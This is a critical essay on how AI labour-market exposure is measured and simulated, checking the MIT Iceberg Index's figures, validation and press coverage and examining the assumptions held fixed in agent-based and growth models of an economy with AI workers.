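### Two percentages and their dollars

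The report pairs 11.7% with about $1.2 trillion in wages and puts the labour market at $9.4 trillion. But 11.7% of $9.4 trillion is $1.1 trillion, and $1.2 trillion is 12.8%. The 11.7% may be a simple average over the states, which counts Wyoming as much as California, while the dollar figure is a national total. The report describes values "averaging" 11.7% but does not specify how they were averaged.

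The other main figure is the Surface Index, which covers only computing and technology occupations. It is 2.2% of wage value, or $211 billion, "across 1.9 million workers". That is $111,000 per worker, close to a full year's pay in these occupations. Either the index treats these jobs as almost entirely automatable, or the 2.2% is the occupations' total pay rather than the exposed part. The report's wording supports both readings. Its conclusion, for example, gives 2.2% as the technology occupations' own share of wage value, which fits the second. If the second reading is right, the claim that hidden exposure is five times visible exposure compares exposed wages with total wages.

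The report also gives inconsistent figures for Ohio, 11.8% in one section and 11.34% in another. This difference is larger than the one between Iowa (12.22%) and Virginia (12.48%), so a ranking of states by this index may depend on small changes in the calculation.

### What the validation tested

The report describes the index as validated with real-world data, and gives two results, 85% and 69%.

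The 85% comes from a test of whether people move between occupations with similar skills. In the text, 85% of common career moves are between occupations that the method rates as highly similar. In the caption of the accompanying figure, 85% of the highly similar pairs correspond to actual career moves. The first claim can be true without the second. If people commonly make 1,000 kinds of move and the method rates 10,000 pairs as highly similar, it could find 850 of the moves even though more than nine in ten of those pairs match no common move.

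Both the skills and the career moves also come from O\*NET. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares working conditions with AI exposure, warns that its own O\*NET-based measures still depend on a common source even when they agree. The bigger limitation is that the test involves no AI. It supports the description of occupations, but the result would still be 85% if none of the 13,000 tools worked.

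The 69% does involve AI. The team ranked the states by their residents' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and by the Surface Index. They sorted each ranking into three groups and found that 69% of states fell into the same group in both. The test therefore concerns the 2.2% for technology occupations. The report doesn't compare actual use with the 11.7%, which mostly reflects office work, finance and professional services.

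Chance alone would produce some agreement. The published percentages fit 51 places, the states and Washington, DC, of which 35 match. The top and bottom groups have 13 members each, which leaves 25 in the middle. If the groups have these sizes in both rankings, a random ranking would match in

(13² + 25² + 13²) ÷ 51² = 37%

of cases. The result of 69% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers describe "strong consensus at extremes", where 8 of 13 leading and 9 of 13 lagging states match. But that leaves 18 matches among the 25 in the middle, which is a higher rate than at either end.

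The Iceberg Index also reports that its ranking puts 18% of states higher than their use of Claude would suggest and 13% lower, and concludes that the index detects exposure before adoption happens. With 51 places, this is about nine against seven. A comparison of rankings can't support that conclusion anyway, because a state can rise in one ranking only if others fall. The rankings could be identical even if AI use lagged far behind exposure in every state. A better test would be to check in a later year whether use had grown faster in states such as Texas and North Carolina, which the index ranked higher than their use suggested.

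*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which builds an exposure index of its own, raises a further difficulty with using Claude as the yardstick. People use it mostly for computing and other knowledge work, so a test against their usage favours an index that scores low wherever they do not use Claude, whether or not AI could help there. (Anthropic also gave the Iceberg project free credits for using its models.)

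A third result is that state GDP, income and unemployment each explain less than 5% of the variation in the Iceberg Index. Chopra and colleagues conclude that these statistics miss the exposure to AI. They may be right, but a random number assigned to each state would also have almost no correlation with GDP, so the result doesn't show whether the index measures something those statistics miss or is just noise.

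### From "can perform" to "can replace"

CNBC covered the report on 26 November 2025, six weeks after its date. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Has Reached a Level to Replace 11.7% of U.S. Workforce* summarised CNBC's story as an announcement that current AI could replace 11.7% of the US labour market. CNBC also interviewed Prasanna Balaprakash of Oak Ridge, a co-author of the report, who said the team was creating a "digital twin" of the labour market. That phrase describes the platform, but a reader could easily conclude that the 11.7% came from observing the twin.

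The next day Fortune published an article with the same verb in its title, *MIT report: AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce* (Smith, 2025). Smith wrote that AI is now "advanced and cheap enough" to do work equal to nearly 12% of US jobs. According to the article, the research differs from earlier estimates of theoretical exposure because it covers jobs in which AI costs no more than human labour. The MIT report contains no such comparison, and it measures exposure. Smith also wrote that the 11.7% represents 151 million workers, but that is the entire workforce in the model.

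The article has a section headed "A key caveat", which explains that the figure is not a prediction that jobs will disappear. But the same section repeats that the 11.7% reflects "economic feasibility". It then mentions earlier MIT research which found that replacing workers with AI was often too expensive, but doesn't point out that the new report left out the question of expense. A note at the end says that Fortune used generative AI for a first draft and that an editor checked the facts. It isn't clear whether the cost claim came from the draft, the writer or somebody the writer spoke to.

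Gizmodo's *MIT Report Claims 11.7% of U.S. Labor Can Be Replaced* has a bold headline but a sceptical story. It notes that workers constantly handle situations outside their job descriptions, and that it is unclear how the model accounts for this. It also quotes the report's section on limitations, which says that policymakers "cannot wait for causal evidence of disruption" before they prepare. PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce* also qualifies its headline, explaining that the tool does not forecast whether or when jobs will be lost. Fast Company South Africa wrote that the tool simulates disruption down to individual zip codes, but the report maps workers only by county.

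TechInformed kept the condition in a few words, reporting that 11.7% of wage value is "technically exposed" and that the index is not a forecast of layoffs. On the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, Weinstein (2025), in *New MIT study on AI replacing workers*, objected on 29 November that the study concerned tasks, not workers, and called most of the coverage "largely clickbait". Weinstein also doubted that the underlying model was useful at all. By July 2026, Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) had used the right denominator, putting the figure at 11.7% of the wage bill.

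The researchers can reply that their report repeatedly rules out the "replace" reading. It states that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects", and it compares the index to a map of earthquake zones. This defence is stronger than the International Transport Forum's, whose own media releases dropped the conditions, but it is incomplete. Earthquake maps usually draw on records of past earthquakes and give probabilities, whereas the index has no equivalent of either. The report also presents the number alongside job losses. It mentions 100,000 linked to AI in 2025, and one highlighted box moves straight from headlines about "tech layoffs" to a "hidden mass" five times larger. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that five times as many layoffs are coming. Chopra and colleagues also published a version subtitled *Measuring Skills-centered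 Exposure*, in which the box refers to "tech skills" instead, but the numbers are the same.

### Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah

Smith, citing the report, wrote in Fortune that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah had begun using the platform to plan for AI's effect on their workforces. The report describes what states could do with the platform, not what any state has done. It suggests that states check whether their exposure is concentrated in a few industries. Virginia and Iowa have nearly the same index, but Iowa's exposure is spread widely, while Virginia's is mostly in finance and technology, so Virginia could concentrate its training programmes there. However, the team called the top third of states "concentrated", so a third of them would get that label even if all were much alike.

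All three states had a direct connection to the report. Balaprakash is an external member of the Tennessee AI Advisory Council (2025). DeAndrea Salvador, a North Carolina state senator and another co-author, appears in the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council Members*. Two more authors work in Utah's Office of AI Policy. These connections may have helped the states understand the index's limits better than newspaper readers did, but they also mean the states' interest in the index is not an independent judgement of its quality.

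Tennessee has the clearest documented use of the index. Its council's action plan came out on 24 November 2025, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025), two days before CNBC's story. PYMNTS reported that the state had already incorporated the findings.

The index is harder to find in North Carolina. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January record a discussion of automation risks, with Salvador present, but do not mention the index. The N.C. Department of Information Technology (2026) announced the council's finished roadmap on 1 July. In its goal on unemployment and retraining, the council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* instead cites the Boston Consulting Group for the claim that AI will transform about half of US jobs by 2029, and the World Economic Forum for 92 million displaced jobs worldwide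 by 2030. The roadmap recommends a programme, due by December 2028, to identify the workers most at risk using labour-market signals and data on actual displacement. The programme would measure displacement, which exposure does not, but it would detect a problem only after it had begun, a delay the Iceberg team wants to avoid.

### Evidence since the report

MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg* still reports 2.2% and 11.7%, and no results on adoption. Chopra (2026) reused the comparison with GDP, income and unemployment in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, and argued that the aim is to measure exposure earlier, not to predict job losses more precisely.

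That aim is sensible if exposure tends to come before changes in employment or pay, which other researchers have studied with their own measures. The Iceberg report cites an early version of a payroll study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations. The November 2025 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), puts the fall at 16% after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations remained stable. The falls were concentrated where AI automates work rather than where it helps people do it.

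Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, measured exposure by how much people actually use Claude in each of 321 occupations. They found that real wage growth in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6.7% since 2023, but detected no effect on employment. The two studies use different data and methods, and both may be right, since a fall in employment among young workers could be too small to show up in an occupation's total. But an employer or a state official would prepare differently for a loss of jobs among young workers than for slower wage growth.

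The choice of measure also affects who appears to be at risk. *Who Counts as Exposed?* calibrated its index to observed use of AI, which halved the exposure of the lowest-paid fifth of workers compared with a standard benchmark and lowered that of the highest-paid fifth by 16%. How much weight an index should give to things AI could do but nobody yet uses it for depends on the index's purpose, and more evidence about AI can't settle the question. The Iceberg Index counts this unused potential in full. It also adds together work that AI would take over and work that AI would help people do, which had very different effects on young workers in the payroll data.

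## What simulations of an economy with AI workers hold fixed

The Iceberg Index measures exposure before any employer or worker has reacted to AI. Several newer models include these reactions, so they produce figures for wages, jobs and growth. Each model lets some quantities change during a run and holds others fixed, and the choice of which to hold fixed accounts for much of the results.

### A wage gap that also grows without AI

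Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, simulated 1,000 Chinese workers over five rounds, each representing a year. The workers do routine, manual, cognitive or managerial work, and their exposure to AI is low, medium or high. In every round, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives a short description of each worker and answers with one word. Workers with a job can upgrade their skills, migrate to another occupation, resist by staying put, or exit into unemployment. Workers without one can seek a job or remain unemployed. (Whether a language model chooses as real workers would is a separate question.)

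Fixed rules then determine the consequences:

- Highly exposed workers have a 54% chance of migrating or exiting and a 46% chance of resisting.
- Those who resist lose 25% of their pay.
- A successful upgrade raises pay by 21%, and a failed attempt costs 5%.
- Each year, 3% of workers lose their jobs.

The best-paid tenth earned 5.27 times as much as the worst-paid tenth at the start and 7.66 times as much after five rounds. Over the same rounds, the number of people in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to 1. Hu and colleagues take such shifts as evidence that a language model gives workers more flexibility than fixed rules would. But if a fixed rule made 54% of highly exposed workers leave every year and nobody entered those jobs, 180 × 0.46⁵, or about 4, would remain after five years, which is close to the simulated result of 1.

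The numbers in the rules come from research, but the model uses them differently. The 54% is an estimate of the share of Chinese jobs that AI could replace over the coming decades, and the model applies it every year. The 25% comes from a study of what people lose when they are laid off, and the model applies it to people who keep their jobs. The 21% is the pay premium of workers with AI skills over average pay, and the model adds it after each successful upgrade. The 1,000 workers succeeded 1,673 times, so some must have received this raise more than once. Five successes in a row multiply a worker's pay by 2.6.

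The most informative test compares results with AI switched on and off. Hu and colleagues ran each version 30 times, with either the language model or chance making the workers' choices. The table gives the average ratio of top to bottom pay after five rounds.

| Who chooses | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Chance | 5.68 | 5.77 |

If these runs also started near 5.27, more than half of the ratio's increase under the language model happened without AI. AI added about 0.9. When workers chose at random, AI made no clear difference.

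This weakens the study's sensitivity analysis. The team varied the pay rise for upgrading and the chance of finding a job, and concluded that its finding about AI holds up because the final ratio always stayed above 5.27. But the ratio also ends above 5.27 with AI off, so a model in which AI had no effect would pass the same test. Changing the language model mattered more. Three alternatives gave final ratios between 8.78 and 9.82, up to 2.2 higher than the main run, a difference more than twice the effect of AI. The researchers fairly describe their results as "mechanism-based evidence rather than validated forecasts".

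### Growth with AI tools and with AI agents

Other researchers do without simulated individuals. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes a whole economy with a few equations. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace them. Output in the two worlds is

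Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

where K is capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and α is 0.35. If the agents do as much work as all the humans together, the second bracket doubles and output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or 57%. The number of agents grows with investment in computing hardware, and some of them do research, which raises A.

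Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random from chosen ranges. Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points.

After 20 years, an economy growing at 5.8% is 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. According to the report's abstract, this 3.8-point difference compounds to make the Agent World economy nearly four times as large by 2045, but that figure is an average of the size ratios from all the runs (3.6 in the results), and a few runs with explosive growth pull it up. With the median growth rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large.

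Sytsma grades the certainty of the inputs in a table, from "well-established" to "pure speculation". The input that affects the results most, the number of AI workers that a unit of computing can support, is graded "highly speculative", and its highest value is 1,000 times its lowest. If all values in that range are equally likely, 90% of the draws are within a factor of ten of the highest value, but only a third are if each tenfold step is equally likely. The average growth gap therefore depends on which distribution is used, and no data can settle that choice.

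The direction of the result is almost built into the assumptions. In Tool World, only human workers and researchers can do the work. Agent World removes that limit, and Sytsma calls its faster growth "unsurprising" for this reason. The model also assumes that an agent is at least as productive as an average person, although Sytsma accepts that existing systems may not be. Above all, it assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Sytsma describes the two worlds as extremes meant to bound the possible outcomes, not as predictions.

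### The fixed quantities and their counterparts in the fleet models

Six quantities matter most in models of this kind. Most of them resemble an assumption in the Lisbon study.

| Quantity | How models fix it | Counterpart in the fleet models | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Stays at the level of the input data | None: the driverless cars could do every trip from the start | Too little change |
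| Adoption by firms | Immediate, or at a set rate | Full replacement | Too much change, too early |
| Work demanded | A fixed number of jobs or tasks | Fixed list of trips | Too many jobs lost |
| Prices and wages | Constant, or changed by a rule | No prices | Too many jobs lost, too little change in pay |
| New tasks | The same occupations throughout | Fixed list of trips | Too many jobs lost |
| Institutions | One country, no new laws, alignment solved | City boundary | Either way |

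No single model makes all six assumptions, and each can be reasonable for a particular purpose.

### What AI can do

In the Chinese simulation, all manual workers start with low exposure, and a worker's exposure changes only if they change jobs. Five years of AI "shocks" therefore never reach builders or cooks, and manual work stays safe for people leaving other jobs. The number of manual workers grows from 326 to 427.

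Holding AI's abilities constant means assuming that AI stops improving on the day the data end. As a forecast, that would be about as hard to defend as assuming that everybody in Lisbon gives up their car, but it makes the estimated effect too small instead of too large. Readers who have learned from the fleet studies to discount every headline result would make this error worse.

Recent data show how quickly such inputs go out of date. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied records from OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and classed as "agentic" those from responses that end with the model calling other software, for example to run code. Agentic tokens made up 0.3% of the total in January 2025, 8.5% in September 2025, and 76.8%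 in September 2026. Between September 2025 and September 2026, their number rose about 200-fold, from 1.8 trillion a month to 371 trillion. Sytsma's report came out in October 2025, near the start of that 12-month period.

These figures measure use rather than ability, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. Agent and coding tasks also use five to six times as many tokens per request as other tasks, so their share of requests has risen less than their share of tokens. But customers would probably not have paid for so many tokens if agents had not become more useful. A model that held the agentic share constant at its September 2025 level would have been wrong by a factor of nine a year later.

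Sytsma's model does let the number of agents take off. The takeoff comes in a year drawn at random between 2026 and 2030, after which agents can help create more agents. A takeoff one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run, and between 20% and 380% in nine runs out of ten, so the timing of AI improvement can matter as much as its extent.

### How fast firms adopt it

The Chinese simulation has no firms, so no employer decides whether to use AI. Every highly exposed worker feels the effects in the first year. Sytsma assumes that people replaced by AI move into other roles without friction.

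In *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), employers choose whether to replace people with AI. The agent-based model has 25 firms that hire from 300 people and a practically unlimited supply of AI workers, each of which applies to five firms every period. A firm dismisses a person if a capable AI is available and the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing, which is two periods' wages. An AI that costs 70% of the wage saves 3.6 periods' wages (12 × 0.3), so the firm replaces the person. At 90%, it saves 1.2 periods' wages, so the firm keeps the person. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run when AI cost 70% of the wage and nobody when it cost 90%.

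This is more realistic than full replacement, but the simulated firms still know at once what an AI can do, and an AI that passes the test does the entire job. Real firms learn what an AI can do by trying it. *where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says a call costs $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with an AI agent. Yet it reports that some companies dismissed their call-centre staff and rehired them shortly afterwards. It attributes the reversals to the technology not being ready and to customers preferring people.

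In Sytsma's simulations, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045 in runs where AI agents made up 90% or more of researchers, but gained little where they made up less than a quarter. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the share of AI researchers is an outcome of each run, not a choice anyone in the model makes. Where agents are cheap and plentiful, the economy has both many AI researchers and fast growth. The comparison is between economies with different technology, so it does not show what one economy would gain from adopting more agents.

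### How much work there is

The LessWrong post openly assumes a fixed number of calls, equivalent to Lisbon's fixed list of trips: "There really is a lump of calls to answer". If so, each call an AI answers leaves one fewer for people.

In the Iceberg Index example, 400 insurance clerks with AI tools can process the claims that used to need 1,000. Suppose the price of processing a claim falls in proportion to the clerks' time, to 40% of what it was. The number of clerks needed then depends on the elasticity of demand, just as the distance driven did when travel became cheaper.

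| Elasticity | Claims, compared with before | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed lump of work) | the same | 400 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 times | 632 |
| −1 | 2.5 times | 1,000 |
| −1.5 | 4.0 times | 1,581 |

People probably won't have four times as many accidents because claims are cheaper to process, so the upper rows are more plausible for clerks. Other services may have more room to grow. Fortune (2026) cites research on an early AI feature that translated eBay listings and increased exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that something similar may be happening now with labour, which is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier.

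Fofanah tested the assumption that the number of positions is fixed. With fixed positions, AI workers raised unemployment by 23.7 percentage points. When firms could open new positions, the rise was 4.1 points. That rise varied with elasticity, from 7.2 points at −1.5 to 0.3 points at −8, but AI held about a third of the jobs in all the runs with flexible positions. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor predictor of how many people lose their jobs, and a measure of what AI could do, such as the Iceberg Index's 11.7% of wage value, is an even poorer one.

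The parameters are stylised, and Fofanah gives no numerical estimates for real markets. But the simulations with fixed and flexible positions use the same people, firms and AI workers, and their results differ widely, so a reader should first check whether a simulation holds positions fixed.

### Prices and wages

Wages are constant in Fofanah's model. In reality, some people would accept lower pay to keep their jobs, so the model probably overstates job losses, and it omits any loss of pay. The price of AI also matters. Unemployment rose by 4.1 points when AI cost 70% of a human wage, but by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person. Cheaper AI led firms to expand, and people filled some of the new positions. At equal cost, firms dismissed nobody but grew less, and AI still filled many of the openings because it applied everywhere at once.

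In the Chinese simulation, wages change by rule, so every successful skill upgrade earns the full 21% pay premium, however many people acquire the same skill. The simulation tests a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers earning under 80,000 yuan a year. Between 93% and 97% of those eligible took part each year, successful upgrades rose from 1,673 to 1,807, and the gap between top and bottom pay ended up smaller than without the subsidy. But if employers needed only a limited number of workers with AI skills, the premium would shrink as more people trained, and the subsidy would achieve less.

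An economic model can let wages and prices adjust. In *AgentEconomist*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present a research assistant that runs on their simulator, AgentEconomy, in which households, firms, a government and a bank interact in labour and goods markets. Language models start from survey data on real households and make decisions such as how much to work and what to charge. Supply and demand determine wages and employment.

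This flexibility limits the scale of the simulation. A typical session with five households and five rounds of experiments takes about 20 minutes and half a million tokens. Time and token use grow in proportion to the number of households, so the same session with 1,000 households would take almost three days and 100 million tokens. Five households are too few to calculate the ratio of pay between the best-paid tenth and the worst-paid tenth.

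The researchers mention AI regulation and a universal basic income as policies the simulator could examine, but their published case study tests government support for innovation. In the simulation, this support raised household income by 27.9% and consumption by 4.3%. They check the direction of these effects against economic theory and say that the purpose was not to discover new economic laws. AgentEconomy shows that researchers need not hold wages and prices fixed, but it does not yet estimate what AI workers would do. *Position* (2026), which treats predicting AI's effect on labour as a problem for machine-learning researchers, similarly expects such simulations to complement other methods, mainly by generating and testing hypotheses.

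### New tasks and institutions

Workers in the Chinese simulation can move only among twelve fixed combinations of occupation and exposure. Fofanah's firms can add positions, but only of the same kind. Both models leave out jobs that exist because of AI, as the Lisbon model left out trips that people would make only because of the fleet. The Philippine contact-centre association says that AI is already creating new services and job categories (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The association has an interest in saying so, and AI may come to do some of the new tasks too, but assuming that there will be no new kinds of work is extreme.

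Some institutions, such as laws, customs and the organisations that enforce them, would slow the spread of AI. Sytsma's model leaves out political backlash and other countries, and the only legal limit in the Chinese model is a minimum wage. The Chinese model also takes its 3% layoff rate from a survey of American employers, which assumes that Chinese employers dismiss people equally often.

The assumption that alignment is solved instead biases the estimated benefit upwards. The 3.8 points are the gain if alignment succeeds, so the expected gain is smaller if alignment may fail. Sytsma calculates that a planner should still prefer Tool World if its safety and other benefits outside the model were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of present GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Some people would value avoiding a catastrophe at far more than that.

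### Employment in 2025 and 2026

Call centres are a good place to compare such models with actual employment data, because answering routine calls is among the work most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide headcount in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall since 2009. The latest of the eight falls was the steepest, so a model calibrated to the first few would have predicted too gentle a decline.

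The opposite happened in the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations. Its contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4%, and employed 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times by the economist JC Punongbayan. The wider outsourcing industry had aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, which would require 9.6% annual growth, but has since cut its best case to 2.14 million. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that export revenue is still rising while employment growth slows.

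Both trends can be real. The worldwide decline began in high-income countries, and some of their work may have moved to cheaper places, perhaps because AI made the move easier. A model of one country would leave out this shift, just as the Lisbon model left out commuters who cross the city limits. New American rules against offshoring could reverse the shift even if AI did not change.

Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Revelio Labs notes only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots. Punongbayan points out that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation, and cites a study in which AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. If the number of problems were fixed, a 15% rise in output per worker would mean 13% fewer workers. Employment worldwide has fallen by less than half that much, which could mean that demand grew,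 that many firms had not adopted the tools, or both.

Evidence from hiring comes closer to a test. Borri and colleagues measured the exposure of 1,784 American companies to agentic AI by how strongly each company's share price moved with growth in agentic AI use, and compared this with the companies' job advertisements. They used the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's programming agent, as a natural experiment. Over the next six months, job postings grew 4.73% less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The drop was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall. The Apollo study instead found slower wage growth and no effect on employment, so it isn't yet clear whether models should fix wages and let jobs adjust or the reverse.

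The result comes from comparing companies with one another, so it can't be added up into a national total. If customers switched companies, some of the lost hiring would reappear at the companies that gained them. Borri and colleagues also found that existing measures of how exposed occupations are to AI were weak predictors of changes in job postings, which is a reason not to read the Iceberg Index as a forecast.

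The pattern does resemble Fofanah's runs with expensive AI, in which people lost job openings rather than existing jobs. A study of American payrolls up to June 2026, which Punongbayan also cites, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations lagged mainly because of weaker hiring. This supports the model's mechanism but not its figures.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

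Software avoids most of the peak-hour and empty-driving problems of a shared fleet. A call centre that uses AI needs computing power only for the conversations in progress, and other customers can use the same machines when the calls stop. The machines don't have to travel between callers or park.

AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level, according to an estimate that Sytsma cites. The growth model has no explicit limit on energy, so its runs with billions of AI workers may be physically impossible on that schedule.

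A shared fleet needs many passengers to work well, but a single company can automate some of its call handling without waiting for other companies, and it saves money from the first month. The poor results of half adoption in Lisbon are therefore a bad guide to what happens when half of all firms use AI.

Firms also face more pressure to adopt AI than drivers face to switch to a shared fleet. A driver who ignores the fleet loses nothing, and in the Auckland example would pay more to use it because their own car is already paid for. An employer pays wages every month, so replacing a worker saves the wage minus the cost of the AI. The cost of firing discourages replacement, much as a paid-for car discourages switching. When Fofanah raised that cost from two wages to eight, dismissals stopped, but AI still left five people without jobs by taking openings they would have filled. An employer that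 keeps its staff while its rivals cut costs may also lose customers, whereas drivers face no similar pressure when their neighbours sell their cars.

Finally, a car that the fleet replaces has no further effect on the city, but a dismissed worker looks for another job and competes with everyone else who needs one. In Fofanah's main scenario, all but four of the dismissed workers had found work again by the end. Yet total employment was lower by 12 people, and Fofanah attributes seven of those losses to the dismissals, because the dismissed workers had to compete for openings with each other and with AI.

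## Language models as simulated people, firms and traders

Many researchers now let a language model choose what agents do, as Hu and colleagues did for their simulated Chinese workers, instead of writing the rules by hand. The model can then be a new source of hidden assumptions.

In the toy village, Bruno accepts a shared ride because of a rule written into the program. In the newer design, the program sends a language model a short text, called a prompt. The prompt might describe Bruno as a 45-year-old on a modest income and give him two options: ride alone, or save €2 by riding with a stranger and arriving five minutes later. The model's one-word answer becomes Bruno's action, and the run continues as before. The modeller no longer has to guess how Bruno weighs money against time, but there is still a rule. It now lies in the model's billions of parameters, where nobody can read it, and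 in the wording of the prompt, which few readers of the results ever see.

Here the language model stands in for a person, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence that the model chooses as people like Bruno do. A language model can also play an AI agent, such as an assistant that books Bruno's rides. Real assistants run on language models too, so in that case the model isn't imitating a person. The evidence must instead show that the simulated market, with its invented prices, customers and rules, resembles a real one.

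### The argument for simulated people

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) makes the best-known case for using language models in place of people. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally. The paper proposes *Homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher gives money, information and preferences and then places in a situation. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text in which people shop, bargain and explain their decisions, and on much of published social science, and then train the models to follow instructions. The model should therefore be able to apply what it has learned about people to situations for which nobody has written an equation.

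The team tested this on experiments with known human results. In a 1986 study, 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4, assigning it political views from socialist to libertarian and varying the new price from $16 to $100. The simulated respondents disliked larger rises more, and those on the left judged them more harshly. The main pattern held when the team changed the goods and when it had GPT-4 write versions meant to break the pattern.

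The next comparison used a set of experiments from 2002 in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. Without further instructions, the language models chose quite differently from the human players, although their training data almost certainly included the original study. The team then created agents that cared only about their own payoff, only about the total, or only about equality, and looked for the mixture that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish agents, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with equality. When the team tried such mixtures on a different set of games, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094.

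That halves the error, but the remaining error is large. If 0.094 is an average over the games, the simulated share choosing an option typically missed the human share by √0.094, or about 31 percentage points. In the six original games, predicting a 50–50 split every time would have given an error of only 0.074. The new games may be harder to predict, but the calibrated agents did not yet closely match people's choices.

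An experiment on hiring is the closest to the simulations of AI and work. Each of 43 language models played an employer choosing between two dishwashers, one with no experience who asked for $13 an hour and one with a year's experience who asked for $12 to $17. A minimum wage of $15 raised the average experience of the person hired by 0.08 years. When the prompt also gave the typical wage as $12, the increase was 0.27 years. Horton and colleagues suggest that a model without this information makes its own assumption about the typical wage, as a human might.

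The prompt also told the employer to fill the job, so no minimum wage could reduce hiring in this simulation, even though people mostly argue about the minimum wage's effect on hiring. Horton's earlier experiment with real employers, which inspired the simulation, did find little reduction, but the simulation would have shown none whatever real employers do.

Horton and colleagues do not want to replace human subjects. They compare their method to economic theory, which helps researchers decide what is worth testing on people, and they expect it to work best where text on the subject is plentiful and related human data exist for comparison. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulations.)

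### New York in 400 questions

Asking a language model about every resident of a city each week would take millions of queries. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found a way to simulate all 8.4 million New Yorkers during the Covid-19 pandemic with far fewer queries. They extended AgentTorch, a software framework for very large simulations. Ayush Chopra is the first author of both this paper and the Iceberg Index.

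The shortcut relies on the fact that two residents with the same description get the same prompt. The program sorts the population into groups, which the team calls archetypes, by the characteristics that the prompt mentions, such as age, gender, income and place. For each group it asks the language model several times whether such a person would go to work this week, given the number of infections, the length of the pandemic and any government payment. The share of "yes" answers becomes a probability, and the program draws each resident's decision at random with that probability. The number of queries is

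groups × decisions × repeats

and does not depend on the size of the population. One weekly decision for the whole city took about 400 queries, or one for every 21,000 residents.

The team asked the model three times per group, so the probability of working could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the model answered "yes" all three times, everybody in the group went to work. Asking six times improved the results with GPT-3.5, the language model in the main experiments.

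Chopra and colleagues compared the simulated changes in labour-force participation with official statistics for the city's five boroughs from December 2020 to March 2021. The match improved when they added information on infections to the prompt, and again when they added information on government payments. In the end the correlation was positive in three boroughs, which together have about 5 million residents. The team calls this encouraging, but it is weak evidence, because if each borough's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least three of the five would be positive half the time.

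They also fitted the model to past infections and unemployment, then forecast infections 16 weeks ahead and unemployment 80 weeks ahead. This is a harder test, and the table gives the mean squared errors.

| Who decides | Simulated residents | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41 | 2,915 |
| Language model, asked per group | 8.4 million | 25 | 95 |
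| Language model, asked per person | 300 | 57 | 4,312 |

The group method was clearly the most accurate. If unemployment is in percentage points, a squared error of 25 still means a typical miss of 5 points. The method in the last row performed worst, so a few hundred carefully imitated people were less useful than millions of crudely simulated ones. But the hand-written rules applied the same behaviour to everyone, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better rule, such as staying home more when infections rise, would have done as well as the language model.

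The team then used a model fitted to borough data to map how payments affected employment in each zip code. The model could match a borough's total and still be wrong about the zip codes within it.

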